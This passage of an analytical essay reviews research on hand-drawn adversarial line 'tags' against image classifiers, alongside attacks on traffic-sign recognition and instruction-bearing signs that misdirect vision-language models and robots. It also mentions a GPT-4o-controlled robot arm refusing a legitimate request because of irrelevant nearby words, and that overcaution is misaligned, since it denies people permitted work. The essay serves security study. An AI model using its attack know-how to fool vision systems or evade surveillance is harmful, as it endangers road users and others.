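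The figures also fit the view that longer tags did worse because they belonged to images that were harder to attack. If copying error built up with each stroke, the ratio of human to computer successes should be lower with three curves than with one. Instead it rose from 81% to 84% for ResNet-50 and from 66% to 77% for ViT-B/32. Every image in this test got the same number of curves, so the easy images had more curves than they needed. Copying error could still matter with tags of eight or more lines, or even somewhat fewer.

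## The attacker the paper imagines and what follows for physical-world robustness

*Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* has no formal threat model, meaning a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants, beyond the white-box assumption, but its argument implies the rest. People see graffiti all the time and ignore it, and anyone can draw a few lines. Someone could therefore mark a stop sign so that human drivers read it as usual but a driver-assistance system misreads it. Khachaturov and colleagues want designers to plan for this and warn that otherwise a Tesla "may well change its intended route" because of a tag on a wall.

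"Human-Producible Adversarial Examples" mentions privacy and camouflage as applications, and lists evading surveillance, deceiving autonomous vehicles and compromising security systems as misuses. Protecting privacy often means evading surveillance, so whether evasion counts as a use or a misuse depends on who is hiding and from whom.

The argument holds only if four things are true. The attacker must have the model, or the tag must work on models the attacker doesn't have. The tag must survive changes of distance, angle and light. A wrong label must make the whole system do something harmful. And there must be no easier way to do the same damage.

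### Access to the model

Khachaturov and colleagues never tried a tag on a second model, so nobody knows how well tags transfer. The closest evidence comes from Nara and Matsui, who tested hand-copied curves that had fooled one classifier on another, leaving out pictures that the second classifier got wrong anyway. Curves designed for ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/32 in 24–27% of cases, and curves designed for ViT-B/32 fooled ResNet-50 in 17–20%. Curves designed without the random distortions that allow for human error had rates of 0–14%. The curves were 1.5 pixels wide, and a marker's heavier lines might transfer better because they hide more of the picture.

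One reply is that many people use public models without changing them. Khachaturov and colleagues chose YOLO partly for this reason, and an attacker who downloads the same file has the whole model. This reply works well for a small business that runs a free model on its cameras, but less well for a car whose manufacturer keeps the model private.

Attacks on private models sometimes work. In 2019, computed scratches fooled Microsoft's captioning service, though only in image files. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, made without access to the model, consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving. But printing a sign gives an attacker far more freedom than drawing a few straight black lines.

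### Distance, angle and light

Each tag is made for one picture, and the robust loss does not simulate a moving camera. Marks beside an object, like the tape in the paper cup test, can also shift relative to the object. This happens whenever the camera moves if the marks are on a surface behind the object, while lines on a flat sign stay in the same place on the sign.

A marker pen also draws lines that are too thin for most road settings. Suppose a car's camera has 1,920 pixels across a 50-degree view. At 25 metres, each pixel covers about 12 mm, which is wider than an ordinary marker's line, so the line would appear as a faint grey smear, if at all. The attacker would need spray paint or a broad brush, which a graffiti artist could easily use, but this differs from the method the volunteers tested.

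Some printed attacks do survive changes of distance. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) stuck two printed bars onto a real 35 mph speed limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed the sign from four distances and ran four classifiers on each photograph. The classifiers read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases, even though the attack had been computed against a different model, which suggests that it also transfers between models. However, the longest distance was 4.58 metres, which is very late for a moving car to notice a sign.

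In the longer-range test in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the car's detector at 25 and 20 metres.

Khachaturov and colleagues suggest combining tags with the method behind the stop-sign stickers, which accounts for changes in viewpoint. This should help, but a tag would probably need more or thicker lines to work in a wider range of conditions, and tags with more lines did worse when people copied them. A fixed camera, such as one at a car park barrier, probably suits the attacker best because its viewpoint never changes.

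### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Khachaturov and colleagues tested a small classifier on single pictures, although they write about disrupting "advanced object-detection models". They also overstate their result when they say that nine lines "reliably control" a YOLO model in over 80% of cases, because the attacker in those cases caused a wrong label but did not choose which one. In one of the paper's examples, a volcano is labelled a sundial, and it is hard to think of a system in which that mistake would matter.

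The best evidence on what happens in a complete system comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) 2025). The researchers borrowed or rented four commercial car models from best-selling US brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each of three published attacks, including the stop-sign stickers, against two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons.

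The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. The two successful combinations both involved stop signs and the same car, and the attack worked every time in both.

One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment the car might detect it.

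Suppose there are ten such moments, and the attack independently has a 0.9 probability of working at each. It then hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so even a probability of 0.1 per moment gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real moments are not independent, but the effect is large. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50–90% by the usual measures dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

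In the example of the Tesla and the wall, a tag on the blank wall would presumably have to make the car detect something specific, such as a road sign. The car's memory would help the attacker, but this is a targeted attack, and targeted tags mostly failed even on screen. Untargeted tags are better suited to keeping the car from recognizing a real sign correctly, but in that case its memory works against the attacker.

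A car may also run more than one vision model. In the 50-metre test, a second model that outlines objects still identified the stop sign at the distances where the detector failed, and the mismatch between their outputs revealed the attack. An attacker who knew about both models could try to fool them together, though that is harder to do with a few lines.

Cars are still not safe from such attacks. One car from a popular brand failed in all six runs of the two successful combinations, and the manufacturer may have sold many of them. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this seems too high, because they counted all the sales of five brands after testing only one model from each of four.

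### Easier ways to disable a sign

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues make this objection to adversarial stop signs in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Covering the sign or knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model, from every angle and in any light. They add that self-driving cars have to cope anyway with signs that the wind has blown over and with pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them.

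However, they mainly criticized research that assumes the attacker can make only tiny changes. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. They proposed several more realistic kinds of attacker, including one who can visibly change an object as long as its content survives and one who can use any input that doesn't look suspicious. Tags fit these descriptions quite well, so in this respect Khachaturov and colleagues imagine a more plausible attacker than much of the earlier literature does.

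An attacker may also have a decent reason to tag a sign instead of covering it with a bag. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Human drivers will report a bag because it hides the sign from them too, whereas a tagged sign could stay up for months and affect only machines.

But this depends on people ignoring the tag, which Khachaturov and colleagues assumed but did not test. Ten long black lines across a stop sign don't look much like a signature, and some people would probably report them too. An attacker who only wants to cause a crash has little reason to use a tag. A tag makes more sense for someone who wants the attack to go unnoticed for a long time and can check in advance that it works.

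### What robustness scores leave out

Researchers usually measure robustness by limiting how much an attacker can change each pixel, finding the worst change within that limit, and counting how often the classifier still gets the right answer:

robust accuracy = the share of images x for which C(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

Researchers can't check every perturbation δ, so they use the strongest attack they have. A common limit ε on the change to each pixel is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. A black line across a white area changes its pixels by 255/255, about 32 times that limit. A classifier could therefore have an excellent score and still fail on tags. The scores have also been unreliable. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

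Two of the six researchers behind tags later worked on measures of this kind. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of a model's parameters that the data has really pinned down:

N = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the model's loss curves in one direction as its parameters change, and z is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat one adds nearly 0. With z = 1 and λ values of 100, 10 and 0.01, the total is 1.91, so a model with three parameters effectively uses about two.

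Khachaturov and Mullins found that models with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust. They tested several families of classifiers, including YOLOv8, against random noise and small computed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The correlation had some clear exceptions, such as the ResNet family on ImageNet, and they did not test tags. They also found that larger models within a family tended to be more robust. The experiments with tags used the smallest YOLOv8 classifier, so the published success rates may overstate how well the attack works on larger ones. Testing tags on all five sizes would be an easy way to check.

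Defences have a similar gap. Some look for a single compact patch and remove it, but a tag of ten 100-pixel lines can stretch across most of a picture 224 pixels wide, too far for a small window to cover. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) wrote that nobody had yet designed a defence against a handful of separate stickers, and proposed several defences. These might help against tags, but stickers are much more compact than long thin lines.

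A defence that works against one physical attack can make another worse. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared ten defences on traffic signs against printed patches, shadows and patterns of light. For one classifier, compressing the image as a JPEG raised accuracy against patches by 8.7 percentage points but lowered it against shadows by 11.8. Nine of the ten defences made results worse in at least one setting. The exception was their own, which uses written descriptions of the signs during training. With it, correct readings of the real sign with printed bars rose from 6 of 16 to 12 of 16. However, they did not test it against attacks designed using the defended model, which is how an attacker would compute a tag.

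A useful robustness score for tags would limit the number and length of the lines rather than the change to each pixel, and it would have to include tests on copies drawn by people.

### Current models and cameras

There are no known published tests of tags on a current detector or a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text). There is much more research on the other pen-and-paper attack, writing a misleading word.

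Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They asked models to choose between the object and the word. The notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average across 99 models similar to CLIP. The drop was 8.2 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken both.

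Part of the improvement seems to come from the language component of the model. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several versions of LLaVA, an open model, that share the same image-processing component. The version with 7 billion parameters lost 39 points and the one with 34 billion lost 14. A larger language model may be better at recognizing that a note saying "taxi" isn't a taxi, but tags contain no text, so it is unclear whether it would help against them.

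Written words can do more damage when a model controls a machine. In *CHAI* (2025), signs with written instructions misdirected a robotic vehicle in more than 87% of real-world trials. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues tested three simple defences for sorting robots. Masking all text in the camera's view stopped every attack, while the other two were 75–100% and 85–100% effective.

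But robots sometimes need to read text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm, controlled by GPT-4o, that moved a painted toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. Masking text would have prevented the second mistake, but it would also have hidden the wet-paint warning.

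Masking text would not stop a tag either. The closest evidence comes from *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), which found that graphics without words can also mislead vision-language models. Warning the model about such graphics in its instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it, and worked least well on graphics without text. Tags are also abstract marks, so they might work on these models, but the graphics in that study were not lines computed for a particular picture.

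On the privacy side, the most prominent recent test used a printed pattern. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen of the noRecognition project and the car channel Donut Media drove a patterned Toyota Yaris past one of Flock's number-plate cameras. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, as TechSpot reported. He also said his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he had tried.

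The result is less impressive in the fuller account in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only its body, and missed it only after the team covered more of the car, including the windows. Carscoops called the result "wildly impractical" and noted that people could easily spot the car, which makes it nearly the opposite of graffiti that nobody notices. The test also suggests that success against open-source programs may not carry over easily to a commercial camera.

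The day before the demonstration, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) worried in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that such clothing was "mostly security theater". He argued that nobody should trust these products without serious testing, and that even one that passes may stop working when the software changes. Both points apply to anyone who draws a tag for privacy. They usually can't see the output of the camera's software, and won't know when an update has made the tag useless.
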